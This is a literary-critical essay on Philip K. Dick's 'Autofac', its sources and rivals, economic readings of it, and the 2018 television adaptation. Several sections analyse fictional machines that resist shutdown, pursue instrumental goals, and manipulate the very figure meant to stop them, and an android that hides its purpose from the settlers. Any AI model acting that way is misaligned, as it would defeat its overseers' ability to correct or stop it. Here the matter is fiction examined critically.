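Dick could have read von Neumann's lecture, but it was not easy to find. It appeared in a volume of conference papers on the brain, and von Neumann told Lederberg that he had only three reprints left. John Kemeny's popular magazine article on the theory appeared in 1955, too late to have influenced the manuscript. According to History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013), von Neumann "possibly influenced" Dick, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The story lacks the distinctive part of the theory, the description that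 the machine both carries out and copies.

Dick didn't need von Neumann for the idea of self-reproducing machines, because science fiction had used it for decades. Taylor and Dorin trace it through the magazines in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of their history. S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929) has machines that design their own offspring and replace humanity, and John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) also ends with machines as the surviving species. In A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), a spaceship's crew build a self-reproducing factory that makes torpedoes.

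### Other machines that breed

Dick's own closest precedent for "Autofac" is "Second Variety", which *Space Science Fiction* published in May 1953. The Soviet Union has nearly won a world war when the other side's technicians introduce "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that hunt and kill anything warm. Soldiers on that side wear wrist tabs whose radiation disables the claws. Automatic underground factories make the claws, and people keep well away. By the sixth year of the war the claws repair themselves, and new types that Major Hendricks has never seen keep coming to the surface. Hendricks thinks of them as "alive, from any practical standpoint" (Dick, 1953). The factories move on to robots that pass for human, including a small boy with a teddy bear. Hendricks unwittingly helps one leave for the Moon, where the surviving governments are, and his last thought is that the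 robots have begun making weapons to use against each other.

"Autofac" follows much the same course but starts from an order to feed people. This makes it a stronger case for Dick's remark, because weapons that turn on their makers are still doing the kind of thing they were built to do.

Hendricks compares one of the claws to a "hideous metal crab". Five years later, the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov published *Crabs on the Island* (1958), a story about actual metal crabs whose only order is to reproduce. An engineer called Cookling lands on a tropical island less than two miles across with seven crates of iron, copper and zinc. He and his assistant spend three days scattering and burying the ingots, then set down a single solar-powered crab weighing about ten pounds, which Cookling says will test Darwin's theory. As Schlock Value's *Crabs Take Over the Island* (2021) retells it, the crab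 finds some metal and assembles another crab, which starts doing the same.

Taylor and Dorin explain that Cookling's real aim is to breed better and better weapons by making the crabs compete for metal. This works, but eventually a large crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth, which Dneprov mentions earlier, on the beach. The only limits Cookling sets are the stock of metal and the sea, and the metal doesn't last. If the crates held 2,000 pounds (Dneprov gives no weight), that would be enough for 200 crabs. With the number doubling each round, the metal would run out in the eighth, and the crabs could then get more only from each other and from Cookling's teeth.

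John Sladek treated the idea as farce in *The Reproductive System* (1968), which SF Encyclopedia's *Automation* lists among the "pointed satires" on self-sustaining machine life. To get government research money, a toy company that can't sell its dolls builds machines that copy themselves, which nobody much needs. The machines get loose, consume whatever metal they find and threaten the whole world, though it survives. Sladek mocks the people who commissioned the machines and has little interest in whether they are alive.

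Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) offers the best fictional support for Dick's idea. A spaceship lands on a desert planet to find out what happened to an earlier expedition. One of its scientists works out that an alien ship arrived there millions of years before, and that its robots outlived the crew. The robots adapted, reproduced and fought one another for energy. The winners were tiny metal insects, not the largest or cleverest machines. The insects are harmless alone, but they gather into clouds and wipe the memories of people and machines with magnetic fields. Nobody ordered any of this, and no part of the swarm plans anything. The ship's most powerful weapon fails against it, and the humans eventually leave.

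Lem's insects behave as if they had an instinct for survival, which he explains by natural selection. The robots made copies that differed, and over a very long time only those that happened to be good at surviving were left. The factories in "Autofac" don't have that history. Dick describes them as "equal in all respects," their war lasts about a year, and they send out their first offspring on the last pages, so natural selection can't have produced the better bombs or the sealed sections. Either the factories worked these out or the Institute put them on the tapes. O'Neill's comments support both explanations. He says the factories "got so they were dividing up," as though they had changed during the war. But when he feels the floor vibrate, he mutters that the activity was "set to continue after the rest is gone," which fits Pierce's word "programming" better.

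### Too stupid and too smart

In *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, a review from Robotics Through Science Fiction, a roboticist who signs as Robin thinks Dick has put two contradictory technologies into one factory. The first, which Robin finds plausible, is mindless automation that keeps producing after a war has cut the population and its needs. The second is a learning system smart enough to change its whole manufacturing process to resist physical and electronic attack. Robin doubts this in general and rejects it outright for a factory "dumb enough to miss that it is overproducing."

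The usual reply is that being good at reaching a goal doesn't make a machine question the goal. A chess program can find moves that no grandmaster would see without considering whether its opponent wants to keep playing. Robin gives the example of General Motors' heavily automated Saginaw Vanguard plant, which opened in the 1980s. The plant won awards and ran well, but the company closed it in 1992 because too few people were buying the cars. The robots were good at making parts, but managers decided whether anyone needed them, and an autofac is like that plant without the managers.

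This reply isn't quite enough, because overproduction is a matter of fact, and a system that can design bombs ought to be able to count unwanted cartons. But it isn't clear that the network overproduces. Most of each shipment is food, which the settlers eat. The trucks bring things the settlements have ordered, and the tungsten plan depends on a pile of slips for goods the factories could not supply. The network is also running out of materials. The settlers' grievance is that they want to run the machines themselves, which a count of cartons would not reveal. On this point the network makes fewer factual mistakes than Robin supposes.

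The factories are also less clever than Robin supposes, and they don't defeat every attack. O'Neill gets through the Chicago fence, and a heap of old scalpels and magnets sets the factories at war with one another, which ruins them. The Kansas City factory opens its entrance to an almost empty cart while a flying bomb is overhead.

Resisting a surprise attack may not take much intelligence either. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, the biologist Paul Weiss doubted that anyone could build a machine to cope with damage its designers hadn't foreseen. Von Neumann answered that designers need to foresee only the general kind of damage. Armour plate of a given strength will stop any weaker impact, even from a new type of gun. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch then asked about computing machines that could replace their own parts after an air raid and keep working. Von Neumann saw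 no obstacle in principle, only a lack of materials that heal as living tissue does. A crew that welds a plate over any hole provides this general kind of protection, and so do spare sections buried out of reach.

The new bombs are harder to explain away because inventing them takes ingenuity. If the factories can invent weapons to keep supplying people, they should also see that a year of war is a bad way to supply them. If they only follow local rules, such as "collect the missing material and let nobody else have it," the war makes sense, but it is odd that they invent so well. A version of Robin's complaint still holds. The factories fail to notice that they have stopped doing their job, which is worse than failing to notice a surplus.

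### An instinct or an order

An instinct would explain the war, because animals fight over food without asking what it is for. Most of the other behaviour could be explained by a single order to keep people supplied. A factory with that order would repair a broken truck so that it could make deliveries again. It would hunt for tungsten, which it needs to make cutting tools, and try to keep it from a rival. It would also build fences, weapons and buried reserves, because it couldn't supply anyone if it were destroyed. The second representative gives this reasoning in the living room, when it tells the settlers that destroying the network's data-gathering equipment is "detrimental to best human interests." AI researchers call aims like these, which help with almost any final goal, instrumental goals.

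The seeds look like an exception, because a machine with orders to supply people would presumably make milk. The assembly line under the Kansas City ruin is instead making capsules, although the settlement nearby hasn't had a delivery for more than a year.

Simple arithmetic shows that it might not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving assembly line can spend each year either producing one unit of goods or building a copy of itself. Each copy can do the same, and materials are plentiful. The line is ordered to deliver as much as possible within ten years. The lines copy themselves for some years, and then they all switch to making goods.

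| Years spent copying | Assembly lines by then | Goods delivered by the end of year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 |
| 6 | 64 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 |

Under the best plan, the factory delivers nothing for the first eight or nine years. If the order covers twenty years, the factory delivers nothing for the first eighteen or nineteen. If the order has no end date, the factory always has a reason to spend another year copying itself, so it never delivers any goods. An order to supply people can therefore produce the same behaviour as an urge to breed.

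The example favors the factories because it counts a pint of milk in the ninth year as equal to a pint today, though people who starve in the second year won't be alive to drink it. A well-written order would account for that, but the seeds alone aren't enough to infer an instinct.

Better evidence that the factories are alive would be a factory that preserved itself even when this no longer helped it supply anyone. The story comes closest when O'Neill guesses that some capsules may travel fast enough to leave the Earth, which would give "autofac networks throughout the whole universe." Networks on other planets would have no customers. But O'Neill is only guessing, and he has been wrong about the factories before. A factory that shut down when its stopping rule was met would be evidence against the idea, but that condition is never met in the story.

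Both explanations could also be true at different times. Von Neumann's machine can lose the instructions for F, its other products, and still reproduce. Suppose an ordinary new factory spends half its capacity on goods for people and so takes two years to copy itself, while a faulty one that has lost the instructions for those goods takes only one. If there were one of each at the start and enough ore for all, there would be 32 ordinary factories and 1,024 faulty ones after ten years. About 97% of the factories would then make nothing but factories, although no engineer had ordered it and no machine had wanted it. Dick's phrase "begin to show the instinct for survival" would fit the descendants of those capsules better than the factory that fired them.

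## The factories as an economy that cannot stop producing

Some readers think Dick took the industrial economy of the 1950s, removed the people who ran it and left everything else running. On this reading, the story can criticize that economy without anything malfunctioning. The trucks arrive on time and the milk is wholesome, but the factories do damage because they keep doing their job well, year after year, and nobody can make them produce less.

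### Disch's ecological warning

In a 1976 note, which Philip K. Dick Fans prints in full, Dick reports Thomas Disch's view of "Autofac" as an early ecological warning. Dick doesn't quite accept the compliment, and turns immediately to the survival instinct he "had in mind in writing it."

Disch's anthology is better evidence of what he saw in "Autofac." According to SFADB, a science fiction database, *The Ruins of Earth* contains six original stories and ten reprints on ecological catastrophe. The contents list on Goodreads has "Autofac" in the part called "Why It Is The Way It Is," next to Harry Harrison's "Roommates," which is about overpopulation, rather than in the later "How It Could Get Worse," where one might expect a story about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Disch was apparently offering Dick's factories as an explanation of the present. The jacket copy, reproduced in Science Fiction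 Ruminations' *Updates Recent Science Fiction Acquisition No. CCXXXV* (2020), similarly claims that such catastrophes "don't require prophecy, only simple observation," and lists diminishing resources alongside polluted air and water.

Much in the story supports Disch's reading. Judith O'Neill says that if she stamped hard enough she would fall through into a factory tunnel, because there must be mines everywhere by now. The second factory representative knows that raw materials are nearly gone, and it concludes that whatever is left should go into "the manufacture of consumer commodities." It responds to the shortage by trying to waste less on the way to the customer and never considers making less.

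"Autofac" is a warning about running out of minerals, and there is much less in it about nature. Hydrogen bombs, not factories, produced the slag, ash and craters that make up most of the scenery, and the rats, birds and vines seem to be surviving. The settlers object to the mining mainly because somebody else is doing it. When O'Neill says that the network can go on taking their resources forever, Morrison asks, "Will there be anything left for us?" O'Neill wants to restart industrial production, which would require the same ores, and nobody in the story suggests leaving any of them in the ground.

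Heller (2011), in *Chunks of dead trees*, praises the anthology for Disch's "grim, wry fatalism," which he prefers to the period's typical "shrill eco-panic." Dick's story has no character who speaks up for the Earth, so it suits the anthology.

### Pierce on obsolescence and buying habits

Hazel Pierce shares Disch's concern but names a cause, a "non-military treadmill fueled by planned obsolescence and conditioned buying habits." She considers its ecological effects just as deadly and takes "Autofac" as one possible result. Planned obsolescence means making goods that wear out or look dated early, so that customers replace them. Conditioned buying means purchasing out of trained habit, which advertising is supposed to instill.

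"Autofac" has no advertising, shops or money, so Pierce's comparison can't be literal. But it is closer than it first appears, partly because of the opening scene, in which the men smash a truck's whole load and receive an identical one in response. A manufacturer who depends on replacement sales is in much the same position as the network, since a broken radio is worth as much to him as a worn-out one. The network makes no profit from the breakage, but it also treats destroyed goods as demand for more.

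On the night of the tungsten fight, Judith brings O'Neill the factory's certified list of the settlement's orders, with the notice suspending shipments stamped across it. The story describes the list as a tabulation of "requested and factory-analyzed needs," so it combines what people asked for with what the factory decided they ought to have. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that modern industry creates the wants that it then satisfies, largely through advertising. The network doesn't need advertising because it works out what people need and sends it whether or not they want it.

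Pierce is less convincing when she describes the goods as a glut that burdens survivors who are "struggling to establish the necessary agrarian economy." The settlers don't turn to farming in earnest until the deliveries stop, and their pile of back-order slips before then suggests a shortage. Even if the network made exactly the right quantity of everything, the settlers would still have no say in production.

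With the word "non-military," she also makes a distinction that Dick erases. On the night of the tungsten fight, the carts heading for the battle are already carrying guns. O'Neill reads the suspension notice and says the network is "going on a wartime footing." American readers in 1955 had seen this happen in Detroit, where car plants switched to tanks and aircraft in 1942 and went back to cars a few years later. Dick may have picked Detroit and Pittsburgh, the cities of cars and steel, with that in mind, though they are also the first industrial cities an American would think of.

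It is unclear whether Dick is criticising consumer capitalism or central planning. The network has no owners, prices or salesmen. An institute recorded its instructions, gave each factory its own territory and left the factories to calculate what everyone needs, which resembles a wartime planning board more than General Motors. Critics of either system could claim the story with equal ease. Under both systems, production can run without outside control, and the story is most convincing as an attack on that.

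### Reification

In his short description of the story, Steven Owen Godersky writes that the factories still supply everything, "a kind of utopia," but that people want to resume control of "their own means of production," a phrase from Marx. In a 2018 essay, the sociologists Mike Wood and Dustin Stoltz connected "Autofac" with another Marxist idea, reification, in which people face something they made as though it were an alien force.

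Reification literally means "making into a thing." Karl Marx argued that in a market, relations between people look like relations between objects. A weaver and a farmer depend on each other's work, but each sees only that cloth is worth so much wheat. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács developed this into a general theory of reification in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). In his account, people set up an arrangement such as a market, an office or a production schedule, which then runs by its own rules. The people inside it come to treat those rules like the weather, as something to predict and work around, and forget that people made the rules and could change them.

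The settlers behave in just this way. Perine has plotted the truck's arrival times like tides, and he says "We humans lose every time," as if humans had not built the truck. O'Neill crouches at the roadside with a clipboard to find out by experiment how a human invention works. The factory representative is the most literal case, because a person's voice has become part of the machine. Its opening speech is in the cheerful voice of an Institute technician, and O'Neill pictures the dead young man who recorded it. When the recording clicks off, the machine goes on talking with his speech sounds but without his intonation.

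Morrison comes closest to seeing past this. As he swings his pipe, he shouts that "the Cyberneticists have it rigged," blaming the people who wrote the rule. But they are dead or scattered, so he can only attack the machine.

His outburst also shows where the comparison weakens. According to Lukács, the alien force is partly an illusion created by reification. The market has power over people only because they keep taking part in it, so a class that understood this and acted together could change it. O'Neill already knows who built the network, roughly when, and for what purpose, but this knowledge doesn't help him, because the factories really are independent of people and would carry on if everyone on Earth stopped taking part.

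Someone defending the comparison could answer that understanding is of limited help to people in real economies too. A car worker who sees that his firm's yearly model change is wasteful still has to go to work, and the manager who ordered it can't drop it because a rival firm would take the customers. The Pittsburgh and Detroit factories are in much the same position, since neither can let the other have the heap of tungsten. But the worker and the manager could in principle join with others to change the system by law or agreement, and the settlers can't. The story shows what it feels like to be at the mercy of an economy, but is less useful for showing how anyone might escape it.

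### Stories in which plenty is the trouble

Writers before Dick had also imagined machines that supply too much. SF Encyclopedia describes the history of modern utopian thought as largely a shift from faith in automation to several fears about it. One is that machines will use up the world's resources. Another is that people will depend on machines so completely that a breakdown would leave them helpless, as in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). "Autofac" draws on the first fear until the factories go to war, and on the second after that.

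Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot," had tried a stranger version in his novel *The Absolute at Large* (1922). An engineer invents a furnace that converts matter completely into energy, which also releases the God contained in matter, called the Absolute. People near the furnaces become saintly and start giving away their money. The Absolute also takes over the factories and produces unlimited free goods. Since the goods are worth nothing, nobody ships or sells them, so they pile up where they were made while people elsewhere go without. Farmers save the towns from starvation because they are too stingy to give their food away and sell it instead.

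In Čapek's novel, abundance wrecks distribution. Dick's network can't fail this way, because each factory owns its trucks and delivers without being paid. But his story still has shortages amid the plenty. A truck near Kansas City will deliver a new microscope to replace a broken one, while the ruins-squatters go hungry because their town is "not tangent to any of the factories."

Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" appeared in *Galaxy* in April 1954, six months before Dick's agent received "Autofac." In the story, robots make so much that the poor are required to use it up. They live in enormous houses and have to get through a ration of food, clothes and entertainment, while the rich enjoy small homes, plain meals and the right to go to work. Morey Fry, who can't keep up, secretly has his household robots wear out his clothes and use his things for him. He expects to be punished when the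 authorities find out, but they are delighted and adopt the scheme, so robots consume what the factories make and people are free to do something else.

Pohl's joke is closer to Pierce's theme than anything in "Autofac." His characters live in an economy that must get rid of its products, and they were raised to see consumption as a duty. They can also solve their problem inside the system, because it has officials who listen. The Kansas City autofac has no ration board to which O'Neill could appeal.

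In Robert Sheckley's "The Laxian Key," another *Galaxy* story, a machine pours out grey powder, and its new owners can't turn it off without a key nobody has. The story appeared in the November 1954 issue, too late to have given Dick the idea. So at least three writers had sold Horace Gold a story about unstoppable production within about a year.

### Pohl's factories and Dick's

The story most like "Autofac" is Pohl's later "The Waging of the Peace" (1959). According to the review *Galaxy Magazine, August 1959*, the government of the future has outlawed advertising. Without it, people buy only what they need, and demand falls to almost nothing. The automated underground factories keep producing and flood the world with things nobody will buy. They have their own intelligence and defences, and nobody can turn them off. The hero breaks in and briefly stops them. When the factories lose their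 supply of raw materials, they make consumer goods out of force fields instead.

Much of this is familiar: underground factories that defend themselves, consumer goods that keep coming, and a raid that works only for a while. The differences are in what people want and what the factories need.

Pohl writes about a surplus of goods that the public no longer wants, and the change in the law shows that advertising had created most of the demand for them. Dick's settlers want the goods but would rather make them themselves, so Dick is writing about control.

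Dick and Pohl also treat raw materials in opposite ways. Dick's autofacs depend on ore, which is why they are stripping the planet and why O'Neill can start a war with a heap of scrap tungsten. Pohl's factories can do without materials altogether, so O'Neill's plan would not work on them, and they can't exhaust the Earth however long they run. Their only fault is that nobody needs what they make, which suits Pierce's argument about buying habits well. Disch was looking for a warning about the planet, so he had good reason to choose Dick's version.

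The two stories also begin from different mistakes. An emergency left Dick's network running until a set condition is met, but the network's own operation prevents that condition from being met. Pohl's characters cause their crisis in peacetime, with a well-meant reform that abolishes the means of selling goods but leaves the factories alone.

The evidence that Pohl borrowed from Dick is circumstantial. Both stories first appeared in *Galaxy*, and Author Wars' *The Waging of the Peace* lists Gold as editor of the 1959 issue, as he had been in 1955. Pohl was a regular contributor, so he probably saw "Autofac" when it came out. But he was already writing about overproduction before "Autofac" appeared, and he could have developed the idea of buried factories from "The Midas Plague" on his own. Going by the dates, Dick could equally have learned something from Pohl in 1954, though that isn't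 established either.

### What the settlers lose

The people in "The Waging of the Peace" could presumably do without most of what the factories send them, but Dick's settlers suffer when the supplies stop. In the opening scene they live among "rows of neat plastic houses." Thirteen months into the factories' war, the settlements have "fallen into semibarbarism." The streets are shabby, and the remaining goods are broken or half usable. Settlements keep in touch by horse-drawn cart and telegraph. The truck that brings O'Neill to watch the last bomb is rusty and sagging, and Perine is unshaven and picks at an old sore on his chin. Dick doesn't mention anyone dying, but the medical supplies stopped with everything else, and the settlers had already thrown surgical equipment onto the tungsten heap.

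The settlers also lost tools in the heap, which O'Neill ought to have noticed. He has said all along that bare hands aren't enough and that "we've got to start industrial production," yet the bait included precision cutting tools and measuring devices, which a community would need to build machines of its own. Inside the ruined factory he suggests bringing up some of the machinery, but Morrison points out that they have no hoists or winches. The plan was supposed to put the settlers in charge of the assembly lines, but it used up some of their best tools and melted the lines.

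O'Neill's doubts begin as soon as the plan succeeds. The suspension notice leaves him with "a growing, frigid terror," and he says it is too late to change their minds. After the Kansas City factory blows up, he points at the straggling settlement and asks whether this is what they were looking for when they collected the tungsten. He starts to mention the day they complained about the milk but can't remember the word, and Judith supplies "pizzled." Underground, he tells Morrison that the plan "seemed like a good idea at the time."

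The ruins-squatters frighten O'Neill because they show where the settlements may be heading. His account of them changes. When he and Morrison fly over their camp in the Fandom text, they see gaunt people with cleared fields, vegetables, chickens and a horse. Morrison says it is their own fault, since they could move to a settlement. O'Neill defends them, saying it was their town and they are "trying to do what we're trying to do." More than a year later he tells Perine, who wasn't on the flight, that they were like wild animals, "eating roots and larvae," sharpening rocks and tanning hides. He may have seen more than Dick describes, or fear may have coloured his memory. By then the settlers are wearing hides too. Shortly before this speech, Judith picks a pebble out of the soft hide sole of her shoe.

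### Dependence or control

On one reading of the decline, dependence was the real harm, and the end of the deliveries only exposed it. *Galaxy*'s 1955 teaser for the story, quoted in Design World, takes this view. It says that a man naturally wants to stand on his own feet, but asks "how can he when his own machines cut the ground out from under him?" Morrison makes the same protest when he shouts at the factory representative, "we're not children!" On this view, the settlers are growing up in the fourth part, and their poverty is an unavoidable part of that. Dick writes that they have "managed to keep their organization" and trade on a "slow, steady basis," whereas a year earlier all they could do about a bad tank of milk was complain.

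Dick returned to this subject in "Pay for the Printer" (1956), which Philip K. Dick Fans describes as akin to "Autofac." Survivors of another nuclear war rely on alien creatures that copy any object put in front of them, but the creatures are growing old and their copies crumble. Nobody remembers how to make anything, until a man produces a rough wooden cup he has carved himself. Dick plainly admires the cup. If "Autofac" had ended with the wheat fields and the homespun, it would be easy to read the same way.

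But the story doesn't end there, and its characters take no pride in their homespun life. The narrator calls their condition semibarbarism and contrasts it with the "original prosperous neatness" that came from the network. Nobody in the story wants to be a farmer. Even before the fighting, O'Neill pleads with the representative to let people take over the equipment and run it, and as soon as the factory stops running, Perine starts talking about "our own assembly lines."

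This supports the other interpretation, that the factories were worth having and needed to be controlled rather than destroyed. Godersky's "kind of utopia" is an overstatement for a place surrounded by radioactive slag, but the network did feed people for five years when they couldn't have fed themselves. O'Neill wanted to keep the network but change who gave the orders. He destroyed the factories because he couldn't find a way to control them, and he later regretted losing the machines.

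The second interpretation fits O'Neill's words better, and it is more useful as social criticism because it raises the question of who decides what the factories make. Its weakness is that controlling a factory takes skill, and five years of free deliveries gave the settlers little reason to acquire any. If the representative had handed over the synthetic milk equipment immediately, as Morrison demanded, someone in the living room would have had to know how to run it by the next morning. The story never shows whether anyone could, and it doesn't suggest that the settlers would have mined less tungsten than the network did.

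The metal seeds may give them another chance at both. When O'Neill recognises the tiny factory growing in the gully, he says that they are back where they started, "for better or worse," then adds that he doesn't know. Two years earlier he would have been sure it was for the worse.

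## The 2018 television version

The television version of "Autofac" keeps the complaint about a "pizzled" delivery, replaces most of what follows, and lets the settlers win. Travis Beacham wrote and Peter Horton directed it for *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, a series of ten standalone dramas, each adapted from a different Dick story. Juno Temple plays Emily Zabriskie, the settlers' engineer, and Janelle Monáe plays Alice, the android the factory sends as its representative.

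Channel 4 in Britain began showing the series on 17 September 2017 but paused after six episodes, and "Autofac" wasn't among them. Amazon released all ten episodes in the United States on 12 January 2018, with "Autofac" second. Channel 4 showed it eighth, on 5 March 2018, so reviewers number it differently. Julie Berghoff says in Emmys' *Losing Sleep Over Electric Dreams* (2018) that her team had two to three weeks to build the factory and a six-foot drone. "Autofac" was the last episode they shot, and its set was the biggest of the five they built in Chicago.

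### The plot

According to DVDfever's *Autofac*, the episode opens before the war, with Emily on her way to work at a company called Autofac when a rocket destroys New York. Twenty years later she lives in a small settlement at the edge of a wasteland. The company's factory is still running. Its drones deliver clothes, electronics and Christmas decorations that nobody needs, and it strips and pollutes the land to make them.

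Emily shoots down a drone, hacks into it and reports through the factory's old customer service system that a delivery of trainers is "pizzled". Alice arrives in a flying ship and refuses to stop production, so Emily knocks her out and tries to reprogram her. According to Mrs Giggles's summary, *Autofac (2018)* (2020), the reprogramming works. The literary scholars Rocha and Cunha Junior write in *Natureza Programada*, a 2025 article in the Brazilian journal *Rizoma*, that it fails and that Emily gets Alice's help by threatening to switch her off. Their account fits better with the later revelation that Alice had been working for the factory all along.

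Emily enters the factory with Conrad Morrison and Reverend Perine to blow it up. Morrison and Perine have the surnames of two of the three men in Dick's story. The factory's robots kill them both before they can set off the bombs. Emily finds bodies stored in capsules, and one is a duplicate of her.

Alice then explains that the war killed every human. Without people, the factory had no purpose, so it built androids to receive its goods and gave them "perception filters", which stop them noticing that they are machines. When an android develops programming errors, the factory reprograms it. The factory modelled Emily on the woman who invented the Autofac.

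Alice starts to reprogram Emily, but Emily already knows what she is, having cut herself to check, and has hidden a virus in her own code in preparation. The virus spreads into the factory and shuts it down. Emily goes home to her boyfriend Avishai, a librarian who has been saving the old world's books. The other settlers apparently don't know what they are.

Beacham leaves some clues along the way. One viewer in the discussion of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* begun by numaner (2018) guessed early on that Emily was keeping an issue of *Wired* because it named her as the factory's inventor. The viewer had also noticed that she hadn't aged in twenty years, but attributed this to the make-up.

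### How far the episode follows the story

| | Dick's story | The episode |
|---|---|---|
| How people reach the factory | They write "pizzled" on a defect form | Emily hacks a drone and reports the goods as "pizzled" |
| What the factory is for | Supplying survivors with what it calculates they need | Supplying consumers |
| Why it keeps running | Nobody else is making the goods | It makes its own customers |
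| What ends it | A war between factories over tungsten, which leaves an assembly line running | A virus in Emily's code |
| Who is left | People, and perhaps new factories all over the Earth | Androids |

The two representatives differ in how much they reveal. Dick's is a replaceable data collector that hides nothing. When O'Neill tells it that nobody needs the network any more, it answers with the actual stopping rule. Alice refuses the settlers and hides her reason until Emily is inside the factory and at her mercy. Dick's settlers know the rule but can't satisfy it, while the television settlers misunderstand the purpose of the factory they are fighting.

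Beacham also changed the goods. Dick's trucks carry food, medical supplies and tools, and the settlers suffer badly when deliveries cease. The goods in the episode include Christmas decorations, which nobody seems to miss. This makes the case for shutting the factory much simpler and removes the question that troubles O'Neill at the end of the story, whether destroying the network was what they wanted. Rocha and Cunha Junior suggest that he hesitates because people depend on the factories so deeply that they no longer know how to live without them. Emily has no such doubts, and the episode gives her little reason to have any.

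### A factory that makes its own customers

Dick's network compares its own production with everyone else's, and it keeps everyone else's near zero by taking the ore. The television factory depends instead on the number of consumers it has to supply, which was zero after the war. A factory that only responded to demand would have had nothing to do and could have closed. But this one, as Alice says, can make anything it has a blueprint for, including consumers.

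The factory exists to supply consumers, so when there are none, it builds its own. It then has a reason to keep running, because they need the things it makes.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the factory can do 100 units of work a year, each customer uses one unit of goods a year, and building an android takes ten units. In the first year after the war it has nobody to supply, so it builds 10 androids. In the second it supplies those 10 and uses the remaining 90 units of work to build 9 more. If it continues this way, it has about 41 customers after five years, 65 after ten and 88 after twenty. It works at full capacity throughout, and anyone who saw only its orders would think the population was recovering from the war.

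The machines in the story and the episode share a basic fault. Their own activity controls the figure that is supposed to stop them. In the story this is a side effect of mining, and nothing suggests that the network is trying to keep people poor. With first claim on the ore, the settlers might still have met the condition for shutting it down. The television factory changes the figure on purpose. If a settlement learned to supply itself, the factory could keep working by building another settlement or reprogramming that one.

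This plot would not work under Dick's rule. If everyone in his story had died, nobody would have been producing anything, so the inoperative cycle would not have begun and the network would not have needed to invent customers to stay open. Beacham had to replace Dick's rule about supply with a purpose that depends on demand.

The defect form in the story has no box for people who don't want milk. In the episode, the customers are also products, so the factory can treat one who doesn't want the shoes as defective. It can then reprogram that customer instead of reconsidering whether to make shoes.

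The factory's plan to build its own customers has a weakness, which DVDfever's reviewer came close to identifying. In a hostile review that gave the episode three out of ten, he complained that the settlers weren't even opening the packages and asked why they didn't let the drones get on with it. If unopened deliveries count as demand, the factory doesn't need androids with minds, because it could leave packages on empty doorsteps. If the goods have to be used, the androids are poor customers, since they shoot down the drones. Their behaviour is also hard to square with the synopsis on Apple TV, which says that consumers must be "denied freedom of choice and free will" and that the rebels may be "the perfect consumers after all."

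The best defence is that the factory was working from human blueprints. A closer copy of a person makes a more believable customer, with tastes, jealousies and clothes to replace, but it can also refuse. Emily is the extreme case, because the factory copied the person who understood it best and relied on reprogramming to deal with any trouble. She beats it through that reprogramming, which lets her code into the factory's own system.

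### Critics and scholars

Reviewers who liked the episode mostly liked the twist. Den of Geek's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams episode 8 review* finds that Beacham's changes either update the story or add new layers to it. It especially welcomes Emily, since Judith is the only woman in Dick's version and "nowhere near any of the action." That is a little unfair to Judith, who is there for the tungsten fight and sees the Kansas City factory blow up, though she doesn't plan or build anything. The episode gives Avishai the role of the anxious partner who begs the hero not to go. Davies's *Electric Dreams Episode 8* (2018) calls the episode a clever reinterpretation and jokes that next-day delivery, rather than nuclear war, will finish everyone off. Nerdly (2018) gave it five out of five for asking what part consumers play in consumerism.

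Robin, the roboticist at Robotics Through Science Fiction, is the least impressed, and advises people to read the story and then build an industrial robot to dismantle the episode. Part of the objection is professional, because Dick's machines mostly have shapes that suit their jobs, and Robin thinks the episode replaces them with "a boring mishmash" of humanoid robots and personal quarrels. That is a real loss, since the search-bugs and repair crews are among the best things in the story. But the episode's plot needs humanoid robots, because its factory is manufacturing people.

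Reviewers more often complain that the episode is familiar. CultBox's *Electric Dreams* describes it as visually beautiful but hollow, with little happening until Alice appears about fifteen minutes in. Even the favourable reviewer at Den of Geek lists borrowings from *Blade Runner* and *Westworld* and says that Emily meeting her own clone is familiar from "just about everything." Levinson (2018), in *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, also links the episode to *Blade Runner*, because both raise the question of whether the android or its human makers are more human. That question doesn't arise in Dick's story, where nobody mistakes a factory representative for a person.

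Critics also disagreed about the ending. My Creative Ramblings' *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* grants that Dick's last scene brings out the horror of unstoppable consumerism but prefers the hope in Beacham's. Robin objects that Dick's stories usually end with things getting worse. Mrs Giggles thought the episode probably the best of the series so far, but would have cut the final scene because it spoils the build-up of the one before. She also thinks the script lacks the original's hard-hitting social message. The Tech's *The customer's always right* argues that the two versions have entirely different messages. It reads the story as an allegory of how a consumer culture inevitably ends in wars over resources, and the episode as being about agency. The contrast is a good one, but "inevitably" is too strong. The factories fight because O'Neill baits them with a heap of tungsten, and they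 might otherwise have gone on passing each other's ore carts peacefully for some time.

Rocha and Cunha Junior attribute the changes to when each version was made. In the 1950s, they argue, people feared that crude, heavy machines would replace them, and by 2018 they feared losing their humanity to artificial intelligence. So a story about people and machines competing for scarce resources becomes one about a world with no people left. They see both versions as attacks on unrestrained capitalism. Much of their article is about colour. The settlement looks blue and grey even in daylight among green plants, while scenes from before the war are vivid. When Emily comes home after destroying the factory, the settlement turns warm. They concede that colours have no fixed meaning. But the same place changes colour once the factory is gone, so the film-makers evidently wanted viewers to be glad that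 it was destroyed.

Mitchell (2023), in *Science Fiction Re-Visioned*, describes the series as "posthuman Gothic," meaning science fiction that takes up the Gothic's unease about doubles and the border between life and death. He analyses two other episodes, "Impossible Planet" and "The Commuter," but the description also suits "Autofac" well, since Emily is the double of a dead woman and meets a double of her own. He thinks such fiction can be hopeful about what comes after the human, and Emily makes a similar argument to Alice when she calls the androids humanity's second chance.

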